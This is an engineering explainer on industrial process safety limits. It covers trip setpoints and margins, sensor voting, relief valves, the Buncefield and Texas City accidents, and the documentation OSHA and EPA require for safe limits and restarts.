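A trip automatically takes the action that the Toledo refinery left to its operators. It has three parts: a sensor, a logic solver (a set of relays or a computer that compares the sensor's reading with the setpoint), and a final element, usually a valve or a pump switch, that puts the process in a safe state. Engineers call the three parts together a loop. For a storage tank, the safe state is no inflow.

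The final element should preferably move to its safe state when its power fails, like a valve that a spring closes when the air supply is lost. Some electric valves instead stay where they are. For these, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) recommends a backup power supply and an alert when the main supply fails. This British guide to preventing tank overfills is by the Process Safety Leadership Group (PSLG), which developed standards for fuel depots after the Buncefield explosion of 2005.

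### Adding up the response time

The trip setpoint has to be far enough inside the safe limit for the whole loop to act in time, and far enough beyond the alarm to give an operator a fair chance to correct the problem first. Suppose gas enters a vessel through an 8-inch pipe and leaves through a control valve. The pressure is normally up to 8 barg, and the vessel's maximum allowable working pressure is 10 barg, which is also the safe limit and the pressure at which the relief valve should open. If the outlet jams shut, the pressure rises by 0.04 bar a second.

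| Step | Time | Pressure rise |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor registers the pressure | 1 s | 0.04 bar |
| The logic solver orders the trip | 1 s | 0.04 bar |
| Air leaves the valve's actuator | 1 s | 0.04 bar |
| The inlet valve closes | 8 s | 0.32 bar |
| Total | 11 s | 0.44 bar |

The sensor and valve times are within the typical ranges in PTQ, which gives 0.5 to 1 second per inch of diameter for an air-operated valve. The other figures are invented.

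The pressure keeps rising after the valve closes because gas in the pipe between the valve and the vessel continues to flow in, and any warm liquid in the vessel continues to evaporate. Suppose this overshoot adds 0.2 bar, and instrument error could add another 0.1 bar. The total is 0.74 bar, so the highest setpoint that keeps the vessel below 10 barg is 9.26 barg.

The trip should also act before the relief valve releases any gas. Relief valves do not open at exactly their set pressure. An older edition of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) code, reproduced by the Wisconsin Legislature, allows a tolerance of 3% at this pressure. The valve might therefore open at 9.7 barg, which lowers the highest trip setpoint to 8.96 barg, and the company chooses 8.9 barg.

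At 0.04 bar a second, the pressure takes 27.5 seconds to go from 8.9 to 10 barg. The loop takes 11 of those seconds, and overshoot and instrument error account for the equivalent of another 7.5. PTQ lists response times of up to 25 seconds for pressure sensors that work through a long, fluid-filled capillary tube. A sensor that slow would require the trip to act at about 8.0 barg, the top of the normal range, which would leave no room for an alarm.

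If the alarm is set at 8.3 barg and the outlet jams, an operator has 15 seconds before the trip. Nobody can diagnose a fault in that time, so the company cannot count the alarm as protection against this failure. But if a customer gradually uses less gas and the pressure rises by 0.02 bar a minute, the operator has 30 minutes. The gap between alarm and trip therefore has to be sized for the failures an operator can handle, and the gap between trip and safe limit for the fastest failure the trip is meant to stop.

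Some regulators set both constraints as percentages. The US rule for offshore oil and gas platforms, eCFR's *Pressure vessels (including heat exchangers) and fired vessels*, requires a high-pressure trip to be set no more than 15% or 5 psi above the highest operating pressure, whichever is greater, and at least 5% or 5 psi below the relief valve's set pressure. In the example, these limits are 9.2 and 9.5 barg. A trip set at 9.2 barg would meet both, but the pressure could still reach 9.94 barg, and a relief valve that opened early would act before the trip had finished. The rule also requires enough distance for the trip to shut off the source of pressure before the relief valve opens, so meeting the percentages is not sufficient.

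The first percentage ties the trip setpoint to the vessel's actual operating pressure. If the highest operating pressure fell from 8 to 6 barg, the highest permitted setpoint would fall from 9.2 to 6.9 barg. Whenever the normal pressure changes by 50 psig or 5%, companies have to record the pressure again over a period of 4 hours to 30 days.

### Room for a valve that closes slowly

Tanks fill much more slowly than pressure builds up in gas vessels. PSLG gives the example of a 20-metre-high tank whose roof floats on the fuel. The roof would strike a structural spar before the fuel reached the top, so the overfill level is 19.5 metres. At the maximum filling rate of 1,200 cubic metres an hour, the level rises 4 centimetres a minute.

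| Level | Height | Time to the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Normal fill level | 19.02 m | 5 min |
| High alarm | 19.22 m | 5 min |
| Trip | 19.42 m | 2 min |
| Overfill | 19.50 m | |

The two minutes have to cover the trip and, if it fails, an operator closing another valve from the control room. That seems optimistic, since the operator first has to notice that the trip has failed. The 8-centimetre gap also has no allowance for instrument error, and PSLG calls it a bare minimum that may need to be larger to allow for surges in the level or for fuel that expands as it warms. In another PSLG example, a company without automatic trips bases its margins on timed emergency exercises and allows 10 minutes between levels.

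A faster valve would shorten the response, but suddenly stopping the liquid in a long pipeline causes a pressure surge that can damage the pipe. PSLG therefore advises companies to limit the closing speed where necessary and to allow for the extra liquid that enters the tank. If the response in the example took five minutes instead of two, the trip, the alarm and the normal fill level would all have to be 12 centimetres lower, and the company would lose 60 cubic metres of usable space.

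Switching off a pump avoids the need for a fast valve, but PTQ notes that a motor can take from several seconds to minutes to run down. Gravity may also keep liquid flowing through a stopped pump. PSLG accepts this method only if the remaining flow would not overfill the tank at an unacceptable rate, and calls for someone to close a valve by hand afterwards.

### False trips and voting

A sensor that wrongly reads high can shut down a healthy process, and the disruption may spread beyond the equipment that trips. At the British refinery in PTQ's example, a loss of steam could cause a cascade of safety shutdowns in other units. Each of the five stations that reduce the steam's pressure therefore has its own high-temperature trip, which isolates only that station.

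False trips can also be dangerous. Restarting the process is riskier than running it steadily, and the trip itself may cause a surge or cut off something another unit needs. Where a company can show that an automatic trip on an existing tank would create more serious risks elsewhere, PSLG allows alternative measures that reduce the overall risk by as much. These must still include an overfill prevention system that meets the lowest of the standard reliability levels for trips, which corresponds to reducing the risk at least tenfold.

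If a trip is itself hazardous, that is a reason to leave a wider margin on both sides of the setpoint. The setpoint should be far enough from the alarm that operators have time to correct more disturbances without a trip, and far enough from the safe limit that the trip can act slowly and avoid a surge. Since the safe limit cannot move, the company has to run the process further inside it and accept the lost capacity.

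Another way to reduce false trips is to install several sensors and have the logic solver count their votes. In the following illustration, each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a real high pressure and gives a false high reading once in 20 years. Staff correct a false reading within three days, and the sensors fail independently.

| Arrangement | Chance of missing a real high pressure | False trips |
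|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | Once in 20 years |
| Two sensors, either can trip | 1 in 10,000 | Once in 10 years |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 1 in 50 | Once in 24,000 years |
| Three sensors, two must agree | 1 in 3,400 | Once in 8,000 years |

With two sensors, the company has to choose between missing fewer real hazards and having fewer false trips. Two-out-of-three voting reduces both compared with a single sensor, because the trip still works if one sensor is dead, and a single faulty reading cannot set it off. It misses about three times as many real hazards as two sensors that can each trip alone, but it has almost no false trips. At these rates, a plant with 50 single-sensor trips would have two or three false trips a year.

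The very small numbers depend on the sensors failing independently. PSLG's sample calculation assumes that 2% of undetected failures have a common cause, such as a calibration mistake repeated on every sensor. If 2% of both missed and false readings affected all three sensors in the illustration, the voted system would miss about one in 2,000 real high pressures and trip falsely about once in 900 years.

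Voting among sensors also does not protect against a stuck valve or a failed logic solver. PSLG compares a trip with one sensor and one valve to a trip with two of each, using failure rates that it labels fictitious. The chance of failure falls from about 1 in 265 to 1 in 900, a much smaller improvement than for the sensors alone. Both versions have a single logic solver, which accounts for nearly two thirds of the risk remaining in the second.

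### The relief valve

If the trip fails or acts too late, the vessel depends on its relief valve. In the simplest design, a spring holds the valve shut until the pressure overcomes it, so the valve needs no separate sensor, computer or power supply. The offshore rule normally caps the valve's set pressure at the vessel's maximum allowable working pressure.

A spring-loaded valve usually needs some extra pressure to open fully, so the pressure keeps rising after the valve starts to open. Under the ASME code that the Wisconsin Legislature reproduces, the pressure may exceed the maximum allowable working pressure by a limited amount while the valve protects the vessel.

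| Situation | Permitted excess | Highest pressure in the example |
|---|---|---|
| One relief device | 10% or 3 psi, whichever is greater | 11.0 barg |
| Several relief devices | 16% or 4 psi, whichever is greater | 11.6 barg |
| Fire or other unexpected external heat | 21% | 12.1 barg |

Engineers have to choose a valve large enough to keep the pressure within these limits at the highest flow the valve may have to handle. A sound vessel should survive pressure above its rating because the rating is well below its breaking point. But a fire can weaken the steel even while the valve keeps the pressure within the limit.

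According to the reproduced code, a device that protects only against fire may have a set pressure of up to 110% of the maximum allowable working pressure. The limit is 100% if the device also protects against ordinary overpressure. The right set pressure may be much lower than these limits. T2's bursting disk was set well below the vessel's rating and still opened too late to stop the runaway.

### Layers that fail together

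Margins between layers give little protection if one fault can disable several layers. PSLG divides an alarm into the sensor, the device that displays or sounds the alarm, the operator, and the equipment the operator uses to respond. For the alarm to be fully independent, none of these may be part of another layer or of the failure that starts the accident. If any of them is, PSLG considers it simplest to claim no risk reduction for the alarm.

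The trip and the tank gauge should also be physically and electrically separate. PSLG's checks for existing tanks include whether the two have independent sensors, logic and power supplies. Separate instruments also allow an alarm that sounds when their readings disagree, like the one Toledo added after its fire.

Maintenance errors can make layers fail together even when they have no equipment in common. If one technician calibrates three sensors with the same faulty reference instrument, all three may trip at the wrong value, and two-out-of-three voting will not reveal the error. Having a second person check the work may not help much either. PSLG warns that someone who expects a check may take less care, and advises companies to claim no risk reduction for checking unless they can justify it.

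### Buncefield, 2005

On the evening of 10 December 2005, a pipeline began delivering petrol to Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil storage depot in Hertfordshire, England. The tank had an automatic gauge and a separate high-level switch, which was meant to close the pipeline valves and sound an alarm if the gauge failed to prevent an overfill. *Buncefield*, a 2011 report by HSE and the Environment Agency, is Britain's official account of the accident's causes.

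| Time on 11 December | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:05 a.m. | The gauge sticks while the tank keeps filling |
| By 5:37 a.m. | Petrol starts to spill from vents in the roof |
| 6:01 a.m. | Someone presses the fire alarm, which starts the firewater pump; the vapour explodes almost immediately |

Over 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped before the explosion, and the vapour cloud was about 360 metres across. A spark from the pump probably ignited it. The explosion injured more than 40 people, but nobody died, partly because it happened early on a Sunday, when the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet. The fire burned for five days.

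The gauge had three alarms at successively higher levels, all triggered by its reading, so when the reading stuck below the first alarm, none of them could sound. The supervisors relied on these alarms to control routine filling, and sometimes let the level pass the second or third on purpose. A single screen showed the readings for all the tanks, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack. More than two and a half hours passed between the fault and the overflow, but nothing prompted the supervisor to check the tank.

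The high-level switch failed because of the lever that technicians used to test it. Raising the lever simulated a full tank, leaving it horizontal allowed normal operation, and lowering it disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the installer, Motherwell Control Systems, appears to have thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering and did not fit it. Without the padlock, the lever could stay in the lower position or fall into it after a test, so the switch could pass the test and then not work.

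PSLG recommends testing the whole loop where practicable, from the point where liquid touches the sensor to the valve. The lever test at Buncefield moved the switch mechanism without using the floating lid that would raise it in a real overfill. But even a more realistic test would not have helped if a technician had then left the lever unsecured. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal into the dangerous position.

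The gauge and the switch were nominally separate layers, but neither was reliable. The gauge had stuck 14 times in a little over three months, about once a week. That is more than 500 times the lowest dangerous failure rate that HSE lets a company claim for an ordinary control system. Motherwell supplied and installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and the depot's management did not check either layer effectively. The Competent Authority found that the gauge's failings increased reliance on the switch, while the switch, which staff frequently left inoperable, increased reliance on the gauge.

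The depot had few other ways to stop the flow. The screen showed a red emergency stop button that some supervisors believed would close the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it. Stopping the pipeline that was filling Tank 912 required a working high-level switch, a manual call point on a neighbouring site, or a telephone call to another terminal. Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. That increase alone would cut the calculated time available by almost 40%.

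After the accident, PSLG recommended that the site receiving the fuel have ultimate control of tank filling, with local valves that do not depend on people elsewhere. It also recommended automatic overfill protection that is separate from the gauge, and regular tests of every part of it.

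## What must be written down for each limit

An operator who sees a level or temperature rising has to know which limit comes next, what happens beyond it and which actions will work, as the unconnected stop button at Buncefield showed. US federal law requires companies to write much of this down, mainly through OSHA's process safety management standard (29 CFR 1910.119).

The rule covers processes that contain at least a specified quantity of certain hazardous chemicals, or at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid. It exempts flammable liquids in storage tanks at or near atmospheric pressure if they stay below their boiling point without refrigeration. A petrol tank like the one that overflowed at Buncefield would probably be exempt.

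### What OSHA requires

The required information belongs in two places, the process safety information file and the operating procedures that operators follow.

| Document | Required content |
|---|---|
| Process safety information | Safe upper and lower limits for items such as temperature, pressure, flow and composition |
| Process safety information | An evaluation of the consequences of deviations, including effects on employees' safety and health |
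| Operating procedures | Operating limits, the consequences of deviation, and the steps to correct or avoid it |
| Operating procedures | The conditions that require an emergency shutdown, and the qualified operators responsible for it |
| Both | Safety systems, such as trips; the procedures also have to explain their functions |

These clauses don't require an alarm or a trip on every variable, and they don't set the size of any margin. A company could put an operating limit one degree inside the safe limit and still have written down everything required. Alarm and trip settings come from hazard studies, industry standards and company practice.

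OSHA can still enforce some of those standards indirectly, because the rule also requires companies to document that their equipment follows good engineering practice. OSHA's *Attachment B Citation Summaries* paraphrases the citations that inspectors had proposed by June 2008 in a special programme of refinery inspections. In one case, a relief valve was set at 270 psig, although the heat exchanger it protected had a working pressure of 150 psig. In another, relief devices were set at 540 and 600 psig on an exchanger with a maximum allowable working pressure of 480 psig. All three settings exceed even the 110% that the ASME code allows for devices that protect only against fire. These were proposed citations, so some employers may have contested them.

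The documented limits also affect maintenance. If equipment is outside the acceptable limits in the process safety information, the company has to correct it before using it again, or correct it in a timely manner while taking the steps needed to operate safely. Without a minimum wall thickness on file, for example, the company has no limit to compare an inspector's measurement with.

### Why the rule contains no numbers

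OSHA explained its reasons in *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), the notice that introduced the final rule. OSHA considered written information about a plant's chemicals, technology and equipment to be the foundation for understanding its hazards. It also reasoned that written procedures would let even a new or inexperienced employee respond to an event in a "preconsidered and prescribed manner".

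The clauses on limits drew little comment, and OSHA gave no separate reasons for them. Congress had already told OSHA, in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, to require written procedures that include "operating limitations".

The notice explains why OSHA preferred general duties to detailed specifications. After a series of chemical plant inspections in the 1980s, an OSHA report concluded that specification standards tend to "freeze technology" and may reduce employers' safety efforts. A fixed margin would also be hard to write into law, since the margin a reactor needs depends on how fast it heats and how quickly its trip works.

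The disadvantage is that each company chooses its own limits and margins. At the hearings, a representative of the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers union objected that the proposed standard would require industry to do no more than it already did. The testimony was mostly about training, but the objection applies to limits too. An inspector can easily spot a missing entry, but needs to know the process well to see that a safe limit is set 20 °C too high.

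### A complete entry for the reactor's temperature

The table below shows what a company might write about high temperature in the batch reactor. In practice this would be one row of a much larger table. All the numbers are invented, and all except the disk's set pressure come from the example in the earlier sections.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Variable | Batch temperature during the reaction, high |
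| Operating limit | 120 °C |
| Safe upper limit | 150 °C |
| Basis for the safe limit | Laboratory tests in which the contents began to decompose at 160 °C |
| Alarm | 120 °C |
| Trip | 131 °C; injects a chemical that stops the reaction |
| Relief device | Bursting disk, 2 barg (see the row for reactor pressure) |
| Consequence above the operating limit | Poor polymer; above about 129 °C, full cooling can no longer bring the temperature down |
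| Worst consequence above the safe limit | Runaway and decomposition; the vessel bursts and releases flammable vapour, which may explode; people nearby may suffer burns or die |
| Authority to shut down | The control room operator, without asking a supervisor |

The steps to correct the deviation need their own table because they change as the temperature rises. The times assume that all cooling has stopped.

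| Batch temperature | Action | Time until 150 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 120 °C | Open the cooling valve fully and check the water flow; start the spare pump or send someone to switch strainers | 36 min |
| 129 °C, or earlier if the cause is unclear | Emergency shutdown: start the injection by hand | 17 min |
| 131 °C | Check that the trip has worked; if not, open the second injection valve and order people out of the building | 14 min |
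| 140 °C | Make sure that everyone has left | 5 min |

Switching strainers takes about 18 minutes, during which the batch would reach about 128 °C. The operator can therefore make one full attempt to restore the cooling before the batch is hot enough to require a shutdown. The last step, injecting the chemical, is set at 140 °C because the chemical takes five minutes to work. If the injection starts any later, the batch will pass the safe limit anyway.

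The second injection valve matters because the trip may have failed when the first valve stuck. In that case, a manual button that opens the first valve would not help the operator.

The written basis for a safe limit lets a later engineer check the number, for instance after a recipe change. For pressure, the basis might be the manufacturer's design data for the vessel. The Louisiana Law Blog adds that if fluid can pass between two connected vessels, the one with the lower rating may set the limit for both. Copying each vessel's own rating into the table could then give the stronger vessel a limit high enough to burst the weaker one.

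### One table or two

OSHA does not require companies to put all this in one place. They can keep the safe limits in the process safety information and the operating limits in the procedures, or put both in the procedures. The consultants Klein and Thompson consider both approaches valid in their Chemical Processing article, the source of the reactor's temperature range.

Separate tables can become inconsistent as a plant's equipment changes. A combined table reduces that risk. It also gets more regular attention, because the company must certify every year that its operating procedures are current and accurate, and operators must take refresher training on them at least every three years. But if the columns are poorly labelled, readers may not know whether a number is a safe limit, an operating limit or an alarm setting.

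A combined table is also easier for operators to consult. OSHA originally proposed that companies communicate process safety information to the employees who operate the process. Many companies and trade groups objected that much of it was too detailed to be useful. OSHA dropped the requirement, reasoning that employees would have a right to see the information and that their training would cover the parts relevant to their jobs. Procedures, however, must be readily accessible to everyone who works on the process.

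With separate tables, the reactor's operator might have the 120 °C limit at hand while the 150 °C limit is in an engineering file. This is a good reason to combine the tables, though the test reports and calculations behind the safe limit can stay in the file.

Even when the limits are combined in one table, the control system has another copy of them. In one of the refinery citations, the written procedure for variable limits did not match the values in the control system. An operator who noticed the difference during a deviation would have had to guess which value was right.

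### Five common failings

OSHA's rule requires companies to audit their compliance every three years. By 2021, plants that existed when the rule was issued had been through seven to nine audits, yet Klein and Thompson still saw the same problems at old and new plants. They do not say how often each problem occurs. The refinery citations include examples of several of these problems.

Some companies have only one set of limits, or refer to their alarm and relief valve settings instead. If the reactor's documents gave only a "maximum" of 120 °C, an operator who saw 125 °C would not know whether to open the cooling valve or clear the building. Alarm settings do not solve this problem, because companies choose many of them for product quality or ease of operation. At one refinery, inspectors found that the company had not defined safe pressures, temperatures or levels for three columns.

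Tables also omit important variables. According to Klein and Thompson, this often happens because the staff who write the tables never look at the hazard study. An operator then has no written response to a deviation that the study team already identified as dangerous. Klein and Thompson also recommend writing "not applicable" when a variable has no upper or lower limit, because a blank could mean that nobody considered the limit.

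Lower limits can matter as much as upper ones. In 2002 a hazard study at one refinery noted that some carbon steel equipment was unsuitable below −20 °F (−29 °C), and propane can be colder than that. By November 2007 the refinery had still not finished reviewing the specification. A low-temperature limit in the operators' table could at least have warned them of this in the meantime.

In other tables, the stated consequences are too mild. For a deviation from an operating limit, companies often write little more than "process upset". For high pressure, auditors find entries such as "lifting the PSV", meaning that the pressure safety valve opens. This describes a safeguard working as intended and omits what happens if the valve sticks or is too small, so an operator may conclude that the equipment will take care of the problem. The team that sets alarm priorities relies on the same description,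 so it may also rank the alarm too low.

Opening the valve can also be dangerous, depending on where the released material goes. Several refinery citations concerned relief systems that discharged through a drum and stack into the air. One company's hazard study had not identified that this could release hot hydrocarbon vapour heavier than air, which could explode. OSHA's rule specifically requires effects on employees, but tables often omit these or mix them with effects on product quality, so a reader in a hurry has to work out which consequences could kill someone.

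Corrective steps are often vague or missing. The rule requires them for operating limits but not specifically for safe limits, although OSHA's guidance treats emergency shutdown as the final corrective step. Klein and Thompson say that companies typically encourage operators to shut down whenever they doubt it is safe to continue, even before a trip acts. That advice is hard to follow without a written condition for shutting down, because a shutdown is costly and the operator may have to defend it afterwards.

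Ten entries in the refinery summaries concern emergency shutdown. In five, the procedures did not state which conditions required a shutdown, and in five they did not make clear who had the authority to order one. Some entries describe both faults. Another company's procedure for a power cut did not tell operators to check that a valve had opened to relieve excess pressure. Operators at the Toledo refinery faced a similar gap in 2022.

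The last failing is to leave out the setpoints of alarms, trips and relief devices. Klein and Thompson call including them best practice, so a company can omit them without breaking the rule. OSHA does advise in its nonmandatory guidance that procedures identify the alarms and instruments that matter during an upset. An operator who doesn't know that the trip is set at 131 °C may not realize it has failed when the reactor reaches 133 °C, and may wait for it to act while the batch keeps heating.

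A table that starts out complete can also become wrong. At one refinery, an emergency procedure required the operator to open a valve on a line that led to a vessel no longer in service. Annual certification should catch such errors, but only if someone compares the procedure with the plant before signing.

Developing the limits can also take years. In 2003, one company's hazard study recommended that it complete its tables of operating limits for vessels and piping. Inspectors found that the company did not fully resolve the study's recommendations until August 2007.

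### How OSHA enforces the rule

Inspectors issued nearly 350 citations under the rule to 14 refineries in the first year of the refinery programme, according to ISHN's *OSHA issues letters to oil refineries stressing process safety*. OSHA said process safety information and operating procedures were among the areas with the most citations, though these categories cover much more than limits. The summaries only paraphrase selected problems, so we cannot tell from them how many refineries had adequate tables.

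OSHA merged the refinery programme into a wider one for chemical facilities in 2017. Its current enforcement instructions took effect in January 2024 and contain answers to questions about the rule and references to OSHA's letters interpreting it, according to the North Carolina Department of Labor's *CPL 02-01-065* (2024). The National Law Review reports that the instructions replaced a 1994 version and removed its audit checklist. Companies that used the checklist to review their limits can still check those limits against the rule, whose wording on this point has not changed.

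### EPA's parallel rule

Many of the same plants fall under the Risk Management Program of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in 40 CFR part 68. According to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile, the program requires safe upper and lower limits in the same words as OSHA. It also requires an evaluation of the consequences of deviations, but without OSHA's phrase about employees.

The difference reflects the agencies' responsibilities. OSHA has authority only over workplace safety, so it left harm outside the workplace out of its definition of a catastrophic release. EPA's programme is also meant to protect the public and the environment. If the reactor came under both rules, the company would do well to add the possible effects on its neighbours to the worst consequence listed in the table.

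On 24 February 2026, EPA proposed to rescind or modify several of its 2024 changes to the programme. Its aims include avoiding duplicate requirements and realigning the programme with OSHA's rule (*Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, 2026). EPA argues that some of the 2024 requirements burden companies without specific data showing that they reduce accidents. The proposal's list of changes includes process safety information, but not operating procedures or their limits.

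EPA accepted comments until 10 April 2026. The proposal will change companies' duties only if EPA issues a final rule. Even then, a plant covered by OSHA's standard would have to document its safe limits, operating limits and corrective steps.

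## Resetting a trip and starting up again

A table of limits shows when a trip will stop the process, but the company also has to decide when the process may start again. Engineers usually design a trip to latch, so the equipment stays in its safe state until a person resets it, even if the variable has returned to normal.

The gas vessel from the section on trips shows why. Its inlet valve closes when the pressure reaches 8.9 barg. Suppose the outlet valve has jammed almost shut. After the trip, the pressure slowly falls below 8.9 barg. Without a latch, the inlet valve would reopen, the pressure would climb back within seconds, and the trip would close the valve again. This could go on for hours and wear out the valve. An operator could not use the pressure gauge to decide whether to restart, because the pressure is normal only while the inlet is closed.

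### From the trip to the restart

A latch does little good if the operator resets it without investigating the trip. The table shows, with invented details, what staff might do after the batch reactor trips at 131 °C.

| Step | At the batch reactor |
|---|---|
| Find the cause | Check the pump, strainer, cooling valve and thermometer against the record of the minutes before the trip |
| Look for damage | Inspect the vessel, its seals and the bursting disk |
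| Restore the protections | Refill the injection tank, remove any bypass and test the trip |
| Meet the start permissives | The control system allows heating only if water is flowing, the stirrer is turning and the injection tank is full |
| Authorise the restart | A manager who was not running the batch reads the test records and signs |

The trip has used up the chemical that stops the reaction, so a new batch would have no protection until someone refilled the tank. After a normal shutdown the vessel is empty, but now it holds half-made polymer mixed with a chemical that would spoil the next batch. *Understanding and managing risk during transient operations*, a paper based on a guideline from AIChE's Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), recommends asking whether an emergency shutdown has damaged the equipment or left it in an unusual safe state, and whether the restart needs its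 own procedure.

A long shutdown creates other problems, including overdue inspections, moisture in the compressed air, instruments stuck from lack of use, and alarms that someone disabled and never restored (AIChE, 2020).

A bypass disables a trip and lets the equipment run. Staff use bypasses to test or repair sensors, and some trips need one at every startup. A pump that trips on low flow could never start without a bypass, because there is no flow until it runs. A timer can limit this bypass to the few seconds the pump needs. Without a timer, someone has to remove the bypass and may forget.

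At Formosa Plastics in Illiopolis, Illinois, an interlock kept each reactor's bottom valve shut while the pressure was above 10 psi. A previous owner had added air hoses that could override the interlock in an emergency. In April 2004 a worker cleaning one reactor apparently went to the wrong one and used the override to open a reactor that was still making plastic. The escaping vapour ignited, and five workers died. Clarke (2022), in *The Hazards of Transient Operations*, notes that a supervisor had to authorise the override but did not have to witness it, and that Formosa had eliminated a job that included overseeing its use.

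### What OSHA requires before a restart

OSHA's rule in the eCFR requires written steps for startup after an emergency shutdown or a turnaround, which is a planned shutdown for maintenance. The startup clause does not cover who may order the startup, whereas the emergency shutdown clause does cover who may order a shutdown.

The rule separately requires a pre-startup safety review before hazardous chemicals enter a new or modified process. The review has to confirm four things:

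- Construction and equipment match the design specifications.
- Safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place and adequate.
- The company has resolved the recommendations of the hazard study for a new facility, or followed its procedure for managing changes in a modified one.
- Everyone who will operate the process has completed training.

For an existing process, the company needs this review only if a modification is significant enough to change the process safety information. It can restart without one after a trip, power cut or maintenance shutdown that leaves this information unchanged, for example if technicians replace the reactor's faulty thermometer with one that meets the same specification. Raising the safe limit from 150 to 155 °C would change the information, so the company would probably need a review.

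Companies can do more than the rule requires. After Hurricane Harvey, CSB (2017) urged plants to follow their startup checklists and carry out pre-startup reviews carefully when restarting.

### Why the usual limits do not fit a startup

During startup, shutdown, standby and similar periods, which engineers call transient operation, variables have to pass through values that would count as deviations in steady running. The batch reactor should stay between 100 and 120 °C while it reacts, but every batch starts at room temperature. A low-temperature alarm at 100 °C would sound throughout the heating phase, so the control system has to suppress it.

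Other limits may be too loose. A temperature of 110 °C is ideal during the reaction, but if the heating steam is still on, the batch will soon be too hot. The heating phase therefore needs a limit on the rate of temperature rise and a temperature at which the steam must be off.

People also do more of the work during startup. According to CSB (2005), many automatic systems run under manual control while staff juggle numerous other activities. AIChE's *Process Safety Beacon* (2005) adds that manual valves may be in the wrong position, operators may be tired from long hours during the shutdown, and managers may want the plant back quickly. Better control systems have made the problem worse in one respect because, as Clarke points out, operators may now work at a plant for years without experiencing a startup or an emergency.

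### How many accidents happen in transient operation

The best-known figure for startup risk is the fivefold estimate given in the section on HAZOP. A CSB safety digest attributes it to a 1995 CCPS book, which in turn cites a 1992 collection of large property losses published by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan. The accidents behind the figure are more than thirty years old. The figure makes most sense as a rate per hour of operation, since startups take up little of a plant's life. In 1996 the oil company Amoco analysed 15 years of its own operations and concluded that incidents were ten times more likely during startup.

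The digest also attributes half of refining incidents to startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. The "2010 study" it cites is *Tame Your Transient Operations*, an article by two ExxonMobil engineers in Chemical Processing. They write that a typical plant spends less than 10% of its time in transient operation but has at least half of its incidents then. On those figures, incidents would be at least nine times as frequent per hour in transient operation as in steady running. The article takes its incident figure from work that Duguid, a consultant, published in 1998. Duguid's *Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries* (2008) reported that 45% of about 1,000 incidents happened outside normal operation. His figure of more than half includes maintenance.

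The clearest recent count comes from *An Analysis of Common Causes of Major Losses* (Jarvis and Goddard, 2017). Jarvis and Goddard, both insurance engineers, examined 100 fires and explosions at onshore oil, gas and petrochemical plants between 1996 and 2015 that each cost more than $50 million. They separated losses caused by failures of the equipment itself, mostly due to corrosion, from all other losses. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

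| Operating mode | Equipment failures | Other losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 31 | 5 | 36 |
| Maintenance | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| Planned but infrequent, such as startup | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Abnormal or unplanned | 3 | 14 | 17 |

Transient operation, the last two rows, accounts for 47 of the 100 losses and for 36 of the 57 not caused by equipment failure. Startup alone accounts for 19, and switching between pieces of equipment for 9. The "abnormal" row probably overstates the share of losses due to transient operation, because almost any accident that develops gradually passes through an abnormal state first. Some losses in the row above it came from batch operations, which are routine for the plants that run them.

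The share for startup is well below the majority that CSB's digest attributes to CCPS. It was lower still in CSB's own early investigations, where 3 of 38 serious incidents occurred during the startup of continuous equipment, although those three killed 22 people. The samples differ too much to be combined into a single figure. All the sources agree that startup is more dangerous than the time it takes would suggest, but the insurance data do not include hours of operation, so we cannot use them to calculate how much more dangerous it is.

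### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. According to CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), it happened during the restart of a distillation tower after a month of maintenance. The 170-foot (52-metre) tower separated raffinate, a mixture of light hydrocarbons, into lighter and heavier parts.

In normal running, liquid filled only the bottom few feet of the tower. The level transmitter covered a 5-foot span within the bottom 9 feet, so operators could not measure any level above that. The transmitter triggered one alarm at 7.6 feet, and a separate switch triggered another at 7.9 feet. No automatic device stopped the feed if the tower got too full.

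Staff had reported that the transmitter was inaccurate, but BP's supervisors decided there was too little time to fix it during the shutdown and planned to repair it after the startup. Operators could not check the level by eye because the tower's sight glass had been too dirty to read for years. Technicians had begun to test the critical alarms when a supervisor told them to stop because the unit was starting up. He then initialled the startup procedure as if the technicians had finished the tests.

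For two years BP had carried out a pre-startup review after every turnaround, even though OSHA's rule does not require one after ordinary maintenance. This time the coordinator responsible did not know the review was required, and nobody did it. It would have included a check of the alarms and required people who weren't needed for the startup to leave.

The night shift filled the bottom of the tower until the transmitter read 99%, although the procedure called for 50%. The first alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed active until the explosion. The second alarm never sounded, and nobody noticed. The crew then stopped the startup and left the next shift a single vague line in the logbook. The startup procedure covered only a continuous startup and gave no instructions for resuming an interrupted one.

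The day crew resumed the feed at 9:51 a.m. The operator at the control board did not open the valve that drained the tower, because he understood that he should not send the heavier liquid to storage. His colleagues outside understood the instruction to be about the lighter liquid. A faulty flow reading also indicated that some liquid was leaving the tower.

| Time | Transmitter reading | Level according to the reading | Actual level, as CSB calculated |
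|---|---|---|---|
| End of night filling | 99% | 9 ft | 13 ft |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.7 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8.0 ft | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

The level reading fell as the tower filled, probably because the liquid became less dense as it heated. Operators were used to seeing the level drop during heating, so the false reading looked right.

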